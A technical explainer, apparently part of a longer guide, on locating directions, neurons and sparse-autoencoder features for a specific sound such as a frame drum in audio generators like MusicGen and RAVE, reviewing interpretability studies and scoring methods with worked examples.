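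In audio, classifier directions can still work for steering. *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (Joe, Harshith and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on the small MusicGen model's residual stream, using 900 ten-second clips for each of four genres. It then added the probe's weights during generation. A CLAP model, which scores how well audio matches a text label, rated the output closer to the target genre in three of four transitions. The score rose from 0.03 to 0.23 from classical to electronic, but fell slightly from electronic to jazz. The paper didn't test the difference in means, which might have done better or worse, and 900 clips per genre constrain a classifier far more than five do.

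The difference in means has a weakness too, which Haufe and colleagues point out: a strong artefact only slightly correlated with the label can outweigh a weak signal that follows the label closely. In a small set of clips, some slight correlations will arise by chance, so the most variable entries can dominate v. Even so, the difference in means seems the better default for five clips, because it has no settings to tune and doesn't require a covariance that the clips can't provide. If the musician mainly wants to search a library for the drum, a detector is worth building as well.

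### Musical concepts from sets of examples

Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues (2022) were among the first to use CAVs on a music network, in *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier*. Their network takes piano music as a grid of notes and predicts which of 13 composers wrote it; it doesn't generate audio. They collected 30 excerpts for each of three concepts, including the Alberti bass (a broken-chord accompaniment) and "difficult-to-play music". A pianist composed the Alberti bass excerpts specially, varying the key, tempo and melody as much as possible so that they would mainly share the accompaniment.

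A support vector machine separated the concept excerpts from random ones with over 90 percent accuracy for every concept. But the network also associated the Alberti bass with Bach, which is odd because the pattern was first used in the Classical period, after Bach. Foscarin and colleagues suggest that the direction may partly represent simple harmony, which all the Alberti excerpts had in common. So even examples created to illustrate one concept may have other features in common.

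In *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022) worked with real recordings and tested far more concepts. They treated each playlist on the streaming service Deezer as a small set of examples of one musical idea, such as a genre, an instrument, a mood or something more obscure. This is close to the musician's situation because the tracks define the concept and nobody has to label them individually. The network they used, MusiCNN, also analyses music rather than generating it.

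Researchers trained a logistic regression for each of 3,635 playlists, 1,498 compiled by Deezer's editors and the rest by users. The average playlist had 75 tracks and the shortest had 40, with a 30-second preview of each track. Each regression used activations from the network's second-to-last layer. The researchers used 70 percent of the examples for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. Average test accuracy was 83.8 percent. On a separate, professionally tagged music collection, the same method reached 78.3 percent accuracy for genres and 71.3 percent for moods.

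These results suggest that many musical concepts, including some very specific ones, correspond to usable directions in a network that was never trained with the playlists as labels. But "few-shot" here means about 52 training tracks for an average playlist and 28 for the shortest, roughly five to ten times as many as the musician has, so the results don't show that five clips are enough.

Afchar and colleagues discarded 192 playlists with less than 70 percent accuracy. They found that these playlists, such as film soundtracks and new releases, were hard to define by sound. In other cases, the concept was audible but the network didn't represent it. For example, it couldn't distinguish Japanese jazz from British jazz, which differed mainly in the language of the singing.

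Afchar and colleagues also compare concepts by running the examples from one playlist through another playlist's classifier and averaging the probabilities. The average can change when the playlists swap roles, which helps in judging how specific a direction is. Suppose the musician builds a second classifier for hand drums in general. If the five clips score high on it but most hand drums score low on the frame-drum classifier, the frame-drum direction is the narrower of the two. If each set scores high on the other's classifier, both directions probably represent hand drums in general.

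### Recordings or prompts as the source

The closest precedent in an audio generator is *A Quantized Native Runtime for On-Device Semantic Audio Generation*, in which Spanio and Rodà (2026) looked for directions in Stable Audio 3 that correspond to five tastes. People fairly consistently associate some music with sweetness and other music with bitterness. Spanio and Rodà took their steering design from Camporese's *Mood Vectors in Audio Diffusion*, which describes a direction from grief to euphoria in the same model. They chose taste because words describe it poorly in music, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a sound that a musician can recognise but not name.

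Spanio and Rodà started from 377 music clips that people had rated for each taste. For sweetness, they ranked the clips by their sweetness rating, took equal numbers from the top and bottom, and fed them into Stable Audio 3 as starting audio. They recorded the residual stream after each transformer block and averaged it over time. The direction at each block was the difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length 1. They don't say how many clips they took from each end, so the musician can't learn from the study how few clips are enough.

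A second set of directions, built for comparison, came from pairs of captions that differed only in a taste word. These directions can reflect only what the model's text encoder associates with the word, whereas the directions from recordings reflect music that listeners rated as sweet.

They then added each direction during generation at increasing strengths. A strength of 0.1 means adding a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation vector at that block. A separate model that predicts taste ratings from audio scored the results. The sweetness direction from captions raised the score by 0.05 at a strength of 0.1 but lowered it by 0.08 at 0.2. The direction from recordings had the same peak gain of 0.05 and still raised the score at 0.2. Its effect also rose more steadily with strength (rank correlation 0.94, where 1 would mean that every increase in strength raised the score).

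The direction from recordings was thus no stronger at its best, but it was more predictable and harder to overdo. Spanio and Rodà used directions from recordings for the rest of their experiments, including the steering tests on all five tastes. They report comparison figures only for sweetness in the smaller of their two models, measured with the taste predictor, so the comparison isn't strong evidence that recordings are better in general.

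The result is still encouraging for someone who starts from clips, because it shows that recordings can supply a direction that changes what Stable Audio 3 generates. However, averaging over time suits a quality of the whole clip, such as sweetness, better than a single stroke of a frame drum. But a drum is a concrete sound with a clear beginning, and the musician can be certain which clips contain it, whereas taste ratings depend on the listener.

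## Which neurons respond to the clips?

A direction combines thousands of activations, but the musician may prefer a list of the individual neurons that become active when the frame drum sounds, with the most selective first. The musician can make this list by scoring every neuron based on its pooled activations for the five drum clips and the comparison set.

### Three ways to score a neuron

The standardised mean difference is

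d = (m₊ − m₋) / s₋,

where m₊ and m₋ are the neuron's average activations on the drum clips and the comparison set, and s₋ is its standard deviation over the comparison set. Many versions combine the spread of both sets, but five clips give a poor estimate of spread.

Ranking accuracy, usually called AUC, is the share of all pairs of one drum clip and one comparison recording in which the drum clip has the higher activation. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The size of the differences doesn't matter, so one loud clip can't dominate the score.

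The last option is to count how often the neuron fires on the drum clips and subtract its usual rate. This requires a threshold for firing, which can be zero in MusicGen's feed-forward blocks. RAVE's nonlinearity lets weakened negative values through, so the user has to choose a threshold. In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) studied a small classifier of genres and instruments and set the threshold at 60 percent of each neuron's highest activation. They accepted a description of a neuron, such as "soft and melodic", if at least half of the matching segments passed that threshold. They then confirmed most of the accepted descriptions with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses the same pairwise comparisons as AUC.

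These scores can disagree. Suppose we test three neurons on five drum clips and 100 comparison recordings. Neuron A is always active, with a mean activation of 1.2 on the drum clips and 1.0 on the other recordings, and a standard deviation of 0.1. Neuron B has an activation of 2 on every drum clip, 4 on ten of the other recordings, and 0 on the rest. Neuron C has an activation of 2 on three drum clips and one other recording, and 0 on the rest.

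| Neuron | d | AUC | Fires on drum clips | Fires on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1.3 | 0.90 | 100% | 10% |
| C | 5.9 | 0.80 | 60% | 1% |

A ranks first by AUC, although it is active on everything. C ranks first by d because it is so rarely active that s₋ is tiny. B has the largest difference in firing rates, but some other sound activates it twice as strongly as the drum does. Neurons that do well on all three scores are a good place to start.

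With this many neurons, some will do well by luck. If the comparison set has 20 recordings, an unrelated neuron has a 1 in 53,130 chance of ranking all five drum clips above them. The large MusicGen has nearly 400,000 neurons, so about seven would get a perfect AUC by chance. With 100 comparison recordings, the expected number falls to 0.004. Shuffling the labels gives a similar chance baseline for any score.

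Even with many comparison recordings, AUC barely separates a neuron that responds only to the frame drum from one that responds to hand drums in general. If 50 of 10,000 comparison recordings contain other hand drums, a neuron that responds equally to those 50 and to the five clips has an AUC of 0.9975, while one that responds only to the five clips has an AUC of 1. Intersection over union is a stricter score. It is the number of recordings that contain the frame drum and also make the neuron fire, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. The hand-drum neuron scores 5/55, or 0.09, and the frame-drum neuron scores 1.

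Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same weakness in image and language models. They took 18 scores of how well a description fits a neuron and tested each by randomly removing half of the correct labels or adding an equal number of wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases. The mean difference and both versions of AUC each failed one of the tests, mainly because they handle rare concepts badly. Correlation and intersection over union passed both. AUC is still a reasonable way to shortlist neurons, but it is a poor measure of how narrowly they respond.

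### Turning a direction into a ranking

A musician who already has a drum direction v can use the network's weights to rank neurons without more recordings. In a transformer's feed-forward block, each neuron has a vector of input weights k, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a vector of output weights u, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. If v has length 1, the two scores are

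input score = (k · v) / |k|, output score = (u · v) / |u|.

A high input score means that moving the residual stream towards the drum raises the neuron's activation. A high output score means that the neuron, when active, moves the stream towards the drum. The output score is probably more useful for changing generated sound, though a neuron can have a high output score without activating on any drum clip. Low scores are weak evidence of a link to the drum, because even if the weights pointed in random directions in a 2,048-dimensional stream, the highest-scoring of a layer's 8,192 neurons would score about 0.08.

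Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, did something similar in GPT-2, a text model. They averaged the activations for 2,000 example sentences into a concept vector, and one variant of their method groups neurons by the product of that vector with each neuron's input weights. Their main method switches off each neuron and measures how much the probabilities of a list of concept words change, but a frame drum has no such list. Because their concept vector is a plain average, it also includes whatever all sentences have in common, so the difference in means is a better starting point for a sound.

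The musician can also compute the difference in means directly on the neurons' activations and use each entry as the corresponding neuron's score. A classifier's weights are less suitable as scores because some of them only cancel noise.

### How neurons in RAVE respond

McCallum and Grierson's study of RAVE provides the most detailed evidence from an audio generator. They played sets of string, drum, vocal and synthetic sounds through each of their three models. The synthetic set contained sine tones from 80 to 800 Hz and pulse trains from 60 to 180 beats a minute, with 500 samples spread across each range.

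First, they measured the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the property, which is 1 if the activation always rises with the property and −1 if it always falls. They ignored the sign and averaged over neurons. Second, they measured the share of neurons whose correlation was above a chance threshold of about 0.09, the value that only 5 percent of correlations exceeded when they shuffled the property labels 500 times. Finally, they trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the property from all the neurons in a layer and tested them on samples left out of training. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the property that a probe predicts.

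| Property | Sounds | Mean correlation | Neurons above chance | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Synthetic | 0.45 | 82% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pitch | Natural | 0.20 | 56% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Tempo | Synthetic | 0.76 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Tempo | Natural | 0.20 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Brightness | Natural | 0.31 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Bandwidth | Natural | 0.27 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

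The nonlinear probes also had a shuffled baseline, and on natural audio they did 13 to 22 times better than it on average.

A property is easy to track in synthetic sounds because it varies while everything else stays the same. In real music, tempo has to be inferred from irregular onsets among other sounds, and McCallum and Grierson suggest that this is why its correlation falls so much further than pitch's. Tests on clean, synthesised drum hits would probably also overstate the results to expect from the musician's recordings.

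Some neurons respond much more strongly than average. Across the combinations of model and natural recordings, the best single neuron had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.90 with brightness and 0.41 to 0.73 with pitch. A few neurons therefore track one property closely, though each was selected as the best of roughly 10,000.

Most neurons are mixed. On natural audio, 59 percent track both pitch and tempo, and 73 percent track at least three of the four properties. But the threshold for tracking is a correlation of only 0.09, which corresponds to less than 1 percent of the variation. A neuron counts as mixed even if its correlation is 0.8 with brightness and only 0.1 with two other properties. Brightness and bandwidth also tend to rise together in real sounds. The 73 percent figure therefore doesn't show that most neurons respond equally to the properties they track.

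### Depth, groups and EnCodec

The probes did best in RAVE's middle layers, but for every property except tempo, the single neurons that tracked it most closely were near the ends of the decoder. McCallum and Grierson suggest this may be because the decoder spreads information over many neurons in its middle layers and concentrates it in fewer neurons near the output. To find single neurons, the musician might therefore start near the ends of the decoder, particularly the output end, although no layer was consistently among the best.

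They also tested whether groups of neurons from several layers do better than whole layers. They divided the decoder into early, middle and late sections, sorted the neurons in each section into six clusters by how similarly they responded to the sounds, and compared the best cluster with the best single layer in that section. The clusters did better only for tempo, where the average correlation rose from 0.233 to 0.257 and the share of neurons above chance from 85 to 91 percent. Even for tempo, the clusters didn't improve the probes. Tempo is the only one of the four properties that unfolds over several seconds, so layers that work at different time scales may each hold part of it.

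EnCodec's decoder gave similar results for single neurons. The average correlation with pitch was 0.56 for synthetic sounds and 0.24 for natural ones, and with tempo it was 0.66 and 0.20. The probes again did best in the middle layers, though this is only an observation about one model. The advantage of grouping neurons for tempo did not carry over to EnCodec, where clusters increased the share of neurons above chance by 3 to 6 percentage points for pitch, brightness and bandwidth but barely changed it for tempo. This makes it hard to conclude that tempo is special in audio decoders generally.

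These results make it less likely that RAVE has a single "frame drum neuron". A frame drum and a piano differ in brightness, bandwidth and rhythm, and thousands of neurons track each of these. Comparing the drum clips with piano recordings would therefore produce a very long list of neurons, most of which also respond to many other sounds. Comparing the clips with recordings of other hand drums of similar brightness and tempo would shorten the list considerably. Still, McCallum and Grierson measured only four continuous properties and did not test for any particular instrument, so a few neurons that respond mainly to frame drums could exist. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate the roles of neurons that respond to many different sounds.

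### Class-specific neurons in an audio encoder

Kawamura and colleagues seem to have found the kind of neurons the musician wants, ones that are specific to a class of sound. They studied an encoder with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, trained without labels to predict hidden parts of spectrograms. They tested it on labelled collections of everyday sounds, speech and music. In most collections, every class had neurons that met their definition of class-specific. A collection with 50 kinds of everyday sound had an average of 38 such neurons per class. A network of the same design trained with labels had about half as many class-specific neurons on average across the collections.

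Their selection rule starts with P(c), the share of clips in class c on which a neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each P(c) by the sum over all classes gives proportions p(c), and the neuron's entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

A neuron that fires for only one class has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally often for ten classes has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. After removing rarely active neurons, they kept the 1 or 2 percent with the lowest entropy and matched these neurons to the classes they fired for most often.

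The encoder may really be more specialised than RAVE. It learned from a wide range of sounds, and its task was to represent them rather than rebuild their waveforms. RAVE's decoder has to produce the right pitch and brightness at every moment, whatever the instrument, so it makes sense that many of its neurons track those properties.

The type of label also affects the result. Every recording has some degree of brightness, so any neuron can correlate with it, whereas most recordings contain no train. A neuron that responds to bright sounds would also look class-specific if one class were much brighter than the rest. Kawamura and colleagues found that neurons for the lowest and highest octaves overlapped between two collections of synthesiser notes, and that jazz and classical music shared many neurons.

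The selection rule may matter most. McCallum and Grierson count how many of all the neurons pass a weak test, while Kawamura and colleagues pick out only the most selective 1 or 2 percent, which any network has. Even these neurons aren't exclusive to one class. For the everyday sounds, 2 percent of the encoder's neurons is about 740, but 50 classes with 38 neurons each make 1,900 assignments, so the average selected neuron must belong to at least two or three classes. Both studies could be right about the same network if it has a few fairly selective neurons and a large majority of mixed ones.

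There is also evidence against the entropy rule itself. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared selection rules in three models that take speech as input and produce text. They switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons that each rule selected for an emotion and measured how well the model still recognised that emotion.

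- Neurons with the largest difference between their firing rate for the emotion and their average rate: recognition of that emotion fell by 13 to 15 percentage points, while the average change for other emotions was at most 2 points.
- Neurons with the largest margin over the emotion with the next-highest rate: the results were similar.
- Neurons with low entropy: recognition hardly changed in two of the models and fell by 6 points in the third.
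- Neurons that simply fired most often for the emotion: in one model, recognition fell by 35 points for that emotion and for all the others, which suggests that these neurons were needed for everything.

In Kawamura and colleagues' test, switching off 22 neurons common to anger and happiness made the encoder worse at recognising both. But switching off 26 neurons common to classical music and jazz mainly improved its recognition of country and pop.

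The musician can adapt the two rules that worked. One subtracts each neuron's usual firing rate, estimated from a few hundred varied recordings. The other subtracts its rate on the most similar sound available, such as another frame drum, which is a much harder test. The simple difference works better with the emotion models than in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because each model had to distinguish only a few emotions, none of them rare.

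### Listening to what a neuron responds to

Scores are based on the musician's clips, but a neuron may respond even more strongly to something else, as neuron B does. Audio network dissection starts with a neuron and looks for the recordings that activate it most. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automated this for networks that classify sound. One model captions the recordings, and a language model summarises what the captions of the most activating ones have in common. The method then removes anything that also appears in the summary for the least activating recordings.

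Wu, Lin and Weng rated these summaries themselves, giving an average of 3.5 out of 5 for 120 neurons in the middle layers of one classifier. They also switched off the neurons whose summaries mentioned a target sound, about 2,800 at a time. This lowered that classifier's confidence by 10.7 for the target and 6.8 for other sounds. In an encoder trained without labels, the drops were 0.65 and 0.55, so the neurons switched off there were hardly specific to the target.

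The same study also seems to conflict with the encoder results. Wu and colleagues found that neurons in the deeper layers of a network trained with labels were easier to describe, while neurons in a network trained without labels remained mixed throughout. Kawamura and colleagues found more class-specific neurons in the network trained without labels. However, the two studies used different measures. Under the entropy rule, a neuron that fires for trains, wind and waterfalls can count as specific to all three, even if the recordings that activate it most have no simple description in common.

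If the list of neurons is short, the musician doesn't need captions and can check each neuron as they would a direction, by listening to its top ten recordings. This takes perhaps half an hour for 20 neurons. If a neuron's top ten are mostly door knocks, it probably responds to sharp attacks rather than to the drum.

### Network bending

Some artists look for groups of neurons so that they can alter a model's output directly. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) describe inserting operations into a trained generator to switch off, amplify or distort chosen activations while it runs. They found that changing one convolutional channel at a time usually has no meaningful effect because the networks are so redundant, so they grouped channels with similar activation patterns. *AttentionBender* (2026) applies bending to the cross-attention of video generators.

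Broad and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on spectrograms from 3,461 music tracks. One group of neurons in its first decoder layer controlled transients, the sharp onsets of sounds. Switching the group off removed the transients from a reconstructed track, and doubling its activations made them stronger. A group in the third layer affected low and middle frequencies. These are single examples, but they suggest that a group of neurons can be useful even if no single neuron in it has a clear role.

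Their method finds groups of neurons without labels, and the artist then has to discover what each group does. A musician who starts from five drum clips already knows the sound and needs to find the group. The 50 or 100 highest-scoring neurons are a natural first choice. But if the comparison set contains few sharp onsets, that group may resemble the transient group above and change every percussive sound in the output, not just the frame drum.

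## Which sparse-autoencoder features respond to the clips?

A list of neurons is hard to use when most of them respond to several kinds of sound. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the model's activations with a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at any moment, in the hope that each has a narrower meaning. Some evidence from audio supports this. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes in audio and produces text, and used captioning software to name the more coherent features. Experts who listened to the matching clips for 50 of these features rated the names 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names given to the model's raw activations.

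### How a sparse autoencoder works

The input is one activation vector h, such as the 2,048 residual-stream values for a single frame in the large MusicGen. An encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a raw strength,

r = ReLU(W h + b),

where W has one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The top-k rule keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, which leaves the sparse code z. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

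ĥ = b′ + Σ zⱼ uⱼ,

where uⱼ is the vector that feature j adds and b′ is another offset. Suppose a tiny dictionary has five features with raw strengths 0.2, 1.5, 0, 0.9 and 0.4, and k is 2. Only the second and fourth survive, so ĥ = b′ + 1.5 u₂ + 0.9 u₄.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise the reconstruction error |h − ĥ|² over a large collection of activations. It uses no labels, so a drum feature emerges only if it helps reconstruct the activations. An older design replaces the top-k rule with a penalty on the total strength of all features, which also pushes most of them to zero.

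Five clips are far too few to train an SAE, but the musician can use an existing one if it was trained on the same model and layer. In *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) used an SAE that Singh and colleagues had trained on the small MusicGen, without training it further. If no such SAE exists, the musician has to train one on a general music collection.

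With k at 100, the top-k rule can keep 100 features even for a recording of one drum stroke, and the weakest of them probably have little to do with the drum. In a dense mix, the rule may drop the drum's feature because others are stronger. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) limits the total number of features across a batch of activations rather than the number for each activation, so a complex moment can use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this limit, so a clip's features no longer depend on what else is in the batch.

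A dictionary can also have fewer usable features than its size suggests, because some never activate on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links these dead features to activation dimensions with outlying values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extra training loss that eliminates almost all of them.

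It's worth checking the reconstruction error on the drum clips before searching for anything. The two SAEs that *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* trained on ACE-Step left 22 and 24 percent of the variance unexplained. If the error on the drum clips is much larger than on ordinary music, the dictionary probably lacks something the drum needs. (Those particular SAEs would be a poor choice for recordings anyway, because they work on cross-attention outputs.)

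### From five clips to a list of features

Given a suitable SAE, the lookup goes like this:

1. Run the drum clips and the comparison set through the generator, with the same text or none, and save the activations at the SAE's layer.
2. Apply the encoder and the top-k rule to every frame.
3. Pool each feature over the frames in which the drum sounds, so that every clip has one value per feature.
4. Score each feature against the comparison set and rank the features.
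5. Listen to other recordings that activate the leading features strongly.

The last step takes about 17 minutes for ten features with ten recordings of ten seconds each. It matters because the first four steps always produce a ranking, and among tens of thousands of features some will match five clips by chance.

Inactive features are exactly zero, so they don't need a threshold for "active" as RAVE's neurons do, but we still have to choose how to pool each feature's activations across frames. Faisal and colleagues multiply a feature's mean activation by its coverage, the share of frames in which it is active. They used this product to pick the clips that best represent each feature, then compared the resulting names with the labels of a collection of everyday sounds. The F1 score was 0.60 for the product, 0.45 for coverage alone and 0.42 for the mean alone.

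The product of mean strength and coverage is a poor score for finding a single drum stroke in a long clip. A feature that responds to the stroke with a strength of 3 in 10 of 500 frames has a mean of 0.06 and a coverage of 0.02, so it scores 0.0012. A feature that responds to faint background hum with a strength of 0.1 throughout scores 0.1, about 80 times as much. If only the ten frames with the stroke are pooled, the drum feature scores 3 and the hum feature still scores 0.1.

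### A catalogue of MusicGen's features

The musician starts with five new clips and looks for the features they activate. The largest search for features in MusicGen went in the opposite direction. Singh and colleagues started with the features, found which of roughly 160,000 clips activated each one, and tried to name what those clips had in common.

The clips that activate a feature most strongly don't show how it responds to the frame drum. The taiko feature might respond to the frame drum at half strength, and the feature that best matches the frame drum might respond most strongly to an entirely different sound.

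Singh and colleagues trained SAEs at five layers of the small MusicGen and five of the large one. At each layer they tried dictionaries with 4 and 32 times as many features as the activation vector has entries, and kept either 32 or 100 features active per frame. They then discarded every feature that was active in fewer than 1 percent or more than 25 percent of the validation tracks, counting a track if the feature was active at any moment in it. These are the numbers that remained in the large model:

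| Dictionary | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 features, k = 32 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8,192 features, k = 100 | 407 | 109 | 147 | 28 | 25 |
| 65,536 features, k = 32 | 30 | 117 | 149 | 135 | 71 |
| 65,536 features, k = 100 | 2,344 | 222 | 412 | 131 | 177 |

The small model contributed only 170 of the 4,697 features that survived. Layer 2 produced the most features, but in the large model, features from later layers matched their automatic labels better on average, so a high count doesn't mean the features are recognisable.

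The musician shouldn't copy this filter. Frame drums probably occur in fewer than 1 percent of the tracks in a general music collection, so the filter would discard a feature specific to them. Singh and colleagues wanted features common enough to interpret reliably, which is sensible for a catalogue.

Singh and colleagues published a listening page with examples for features they labelled by hand. Besides taiko, these include drum rolls and non-Western percussion, which seem the most likely to respond to a frame drum. Others respond to clipping (the distortion of an overloaded recording), near-silence, and music with rain in the background. If one of those ranks first for the musician's clips, the search has probably found the recording conditions instead of the drum.

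Singh and colleagues labeled features automatically in two ways. Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, processed each feature's ten strongest clips, and a set of music classifiers assigned tags from a fixed set. In a test, 80 people each heard three clips for a feature, picked the best of several labels and rated their confidence in it. Confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the classifier tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. These ratings suggest that many labels are plausible, but a confident listener can still choose one that is too broad or irrelevant.

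Existing feature labels may be wrong. Li and colleagues had a newer Gemini model and a professional music producer describe the clips that activated certain features. For one feature, Gemini's caption was "classical, calm", while the producer heard random high-frequency noise. A label such as "non-Western percussion" can help narrow the search, but someone still has to listen to the clips that activate the feature.

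### Why a weaker feature can rank higher

Ranking features by their mean activation on the drum clips favours those that are active on everything. *TADA!* corrects for this with a score borrowed from text search, where a word counts for more if it is frequent in one document and rare elsewhere (TF-IDF). For each feature,

score = m₊ log(1 + 1/(m₋ + ε)),

where m₊ is the feature's mean activation for the concept, m₋ is its mean activation for the contrasting set, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In *TADA!* both means come from audio that the model generated from contrasting prompts, but the formula works for recordings too.

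A closely related weight appears in *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, by Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026). It uses how often a feature is active, regardless of how strongly:

weight = log(N/n),

where N is the number of background recordings and n is the number that activate the feature.

Suppose feature A has a mean activation of 0.9 on the drum clips and fires on 60 percent of the background recordings. Feature B has a mean of only 0.4 but fires on 2 percent of them. By the mean alone, A is more than twice as strong. Multiplying each mean by the weight (with natural logarithms) gives

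A: 0.9 × log(1/0.60) ≈ 0.46

B: 0.4 × log(1/0.02) ≈ 1.56

so B overtakes A by a wide margin.

The formula from *TADA!* uses each feature's mean background activation instead of its firing rate. If each feature is as strong when it fires in the background as it is on the drum clips, those means are 0.54 for A and 0.008 for B. The scores are then 0.94 for A and 1.93 for B, so B still ranks first. But this formula depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were a hundred times smaller, A would lead again, with 0.047 against 0.038. The firing-rate version doesn't depend on scale, so it seems safer for comparing features from different layers or SAEs.

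If a feature never fires in the background, n is zero and the weight is infinite, so Guinot and colleagues add a small constant to n. With a constant of 1 and 100 background recordings, the weight can't exceed 4.6, but 100 recordings are too few to distinguish a feature that fires on 1 in 200 from one that fires on 1 in 20,000. A background of several thousand varied recordings is much better, and the generator only has to process it once.

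As with neurons, a feature that rarely activates on general music may still respond to all hand drums, so the musician also needs recordings of other frame drums.

### Do features chosen for a word match the sound?

Someone who already has an SAE could skip the clips and look for the feature that best matches the words "frame drum". Guinot and colleagues tested this kind of shortcut on SAEs with 4,096 features, which they trained on the output of CLAP and MuQ. These models place music and text descriptions in a shared space but don't generate audio. The usual shortcut compares the text's vector with each feature's vector uⱼ and picks the closest.

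For each of roughly 300 tags, including genres, moods and instruments, several features usually stood out rather than one. Guinot and colleagues then checked whether the features chosen for each of the 20 most common tags were active on recordings with that tag. Often they weren't, and a small classifier using only those features detected the tags about as well as chance (an AUC of about 0.5).

Their own method looks for a small set of features whose weighted sum points the same way as the text's vector while staying close to the vectors of real recordings. The share of the chosen features that were active on tagged recordings rose by 10 to 70 percent. The classifier's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.8, which is still well short of reliable detection.

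One reason to start from recordings is that the musician can read the active features directly instead of guessing them from a word. With either approach, it is useful to check the features against the recordings. For example, features selected with four of the clips should also be active on the fifth.

The study also points to a weakness of any ranking that scores features one by one. Two near-duplicates can both rank at the top, while a feature that adds something different ranks lower. Choosing features by how well they jointly reproduce the drum's effect would avoid this.

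### Describing what a feature contributes

Listening shows what kind of sound activates a feature, but not which acoustic property matters. To investigate this, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) connected features to measured pitch, loudness and brightness in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on compressed audio from two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and from the continuous autoencoder used by Stable Audio Open and the song generator DiffRhythm. Their data was about 31 hours of audio, including almost 8 hours of drums.

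Each property's range was divided into bins, and a linear classifier was trained to predict the right bin from the SAE features. A feature's contribution to a bin's score is its weight for that bin times its activation, so the weights show both what a feature indicates and which features indicate, say, a bright sound.

| Property | Bins | Chance accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 2% | 75–87% |
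| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 5% | 56–63% |
| Loudness, other systems | 20 | 5% | 17–49% |
| Brightness | 20 | 5% | 17–46% |

The chance figures assume that all bins are equally common. Pitch is easy to predict from these features but brightness is not, which is a drawback for someone looking for a drum distinguished mainly by its timbre. However, the scoring counts a prediction one bin away as wrong, and brightness is only a rough proxy for timbre. Paek and colleagues also tracked these properties while DiffRhythm generated music in 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by brightness, while loudness was still changing at the end.

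Gradient attribution measures how much each feature contributes to a particular prediction. Li and colleagues trained a small network on SAE features to predict listeners' ratings of music. For each clip, they multiplied each feature's activation by its gradient (how much the predicted rating would change if that activation rose slightly) and summed the results over time. They correlated these totals with the actual ratings across 270 clips.

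The features with the most positive correlations responded to sounds such as classical strings (0.54) and folk guitar. The most negative ones mostly responded to noise and harsh textures (as low as −0.61). Two responded to silence or to end-of-clip tokens, so a feature can help a prediction without representing anything musical.

Only 365 of the 4,096 features had a usable correlation, presumably because the others were never active on these clips. In the catalogue by Singh and colleagues, no features passed the filter in dictionaries of this size at this layer. Yet predictions from these features alone correlated at 0.79 with listeners' ratings on one benchmark, so features outside the 1 to 25 percent range can be informative.

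A network trained on five drum clips would be useless, but the same idea works with the drum direction v from the difference in means. Because the decoder is linear, we can split v into contributions from individual features. If Δⱼ is feature j's mean activation on the drum clips minus its mean on the comparison set, its share of the direction is

shareⱼ = Δⱼ (uⱼ · v) / |v|².

If the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, the shares of all features add up to 1. This holds only if the pooling for v and Δⱼ is a plain average over the same frames.

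Suppose the three largest shares are 0.22, 0.14 and 0.09, and the shares of all features add up to 0.8. Those three features account for just over half of what the dictionary captures of the drum direction, and the dictionary misses about a fifth of the direction. If the total were 0.3 instead, most of what separates the drum from the comparison set would lie in the part of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct.

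If the comparison set consists of piano recordings, a piano feature has a negative Δⱼ and probably points away from v, so its share is positive even though it never responds to the drum. Considering only features with a positive Δⱼ excludes such cases.

### Splitting, absorption and missing features

The drum may have more than one feature, because larger dictionaries can divide sounds more finely. For example, a "math" feature in a small dictionary may become "algebra" and "geometry" features in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in a text model, where one feature responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". A frame-drum feature might split into one for strokes near the rim and one for strokes at the centre.

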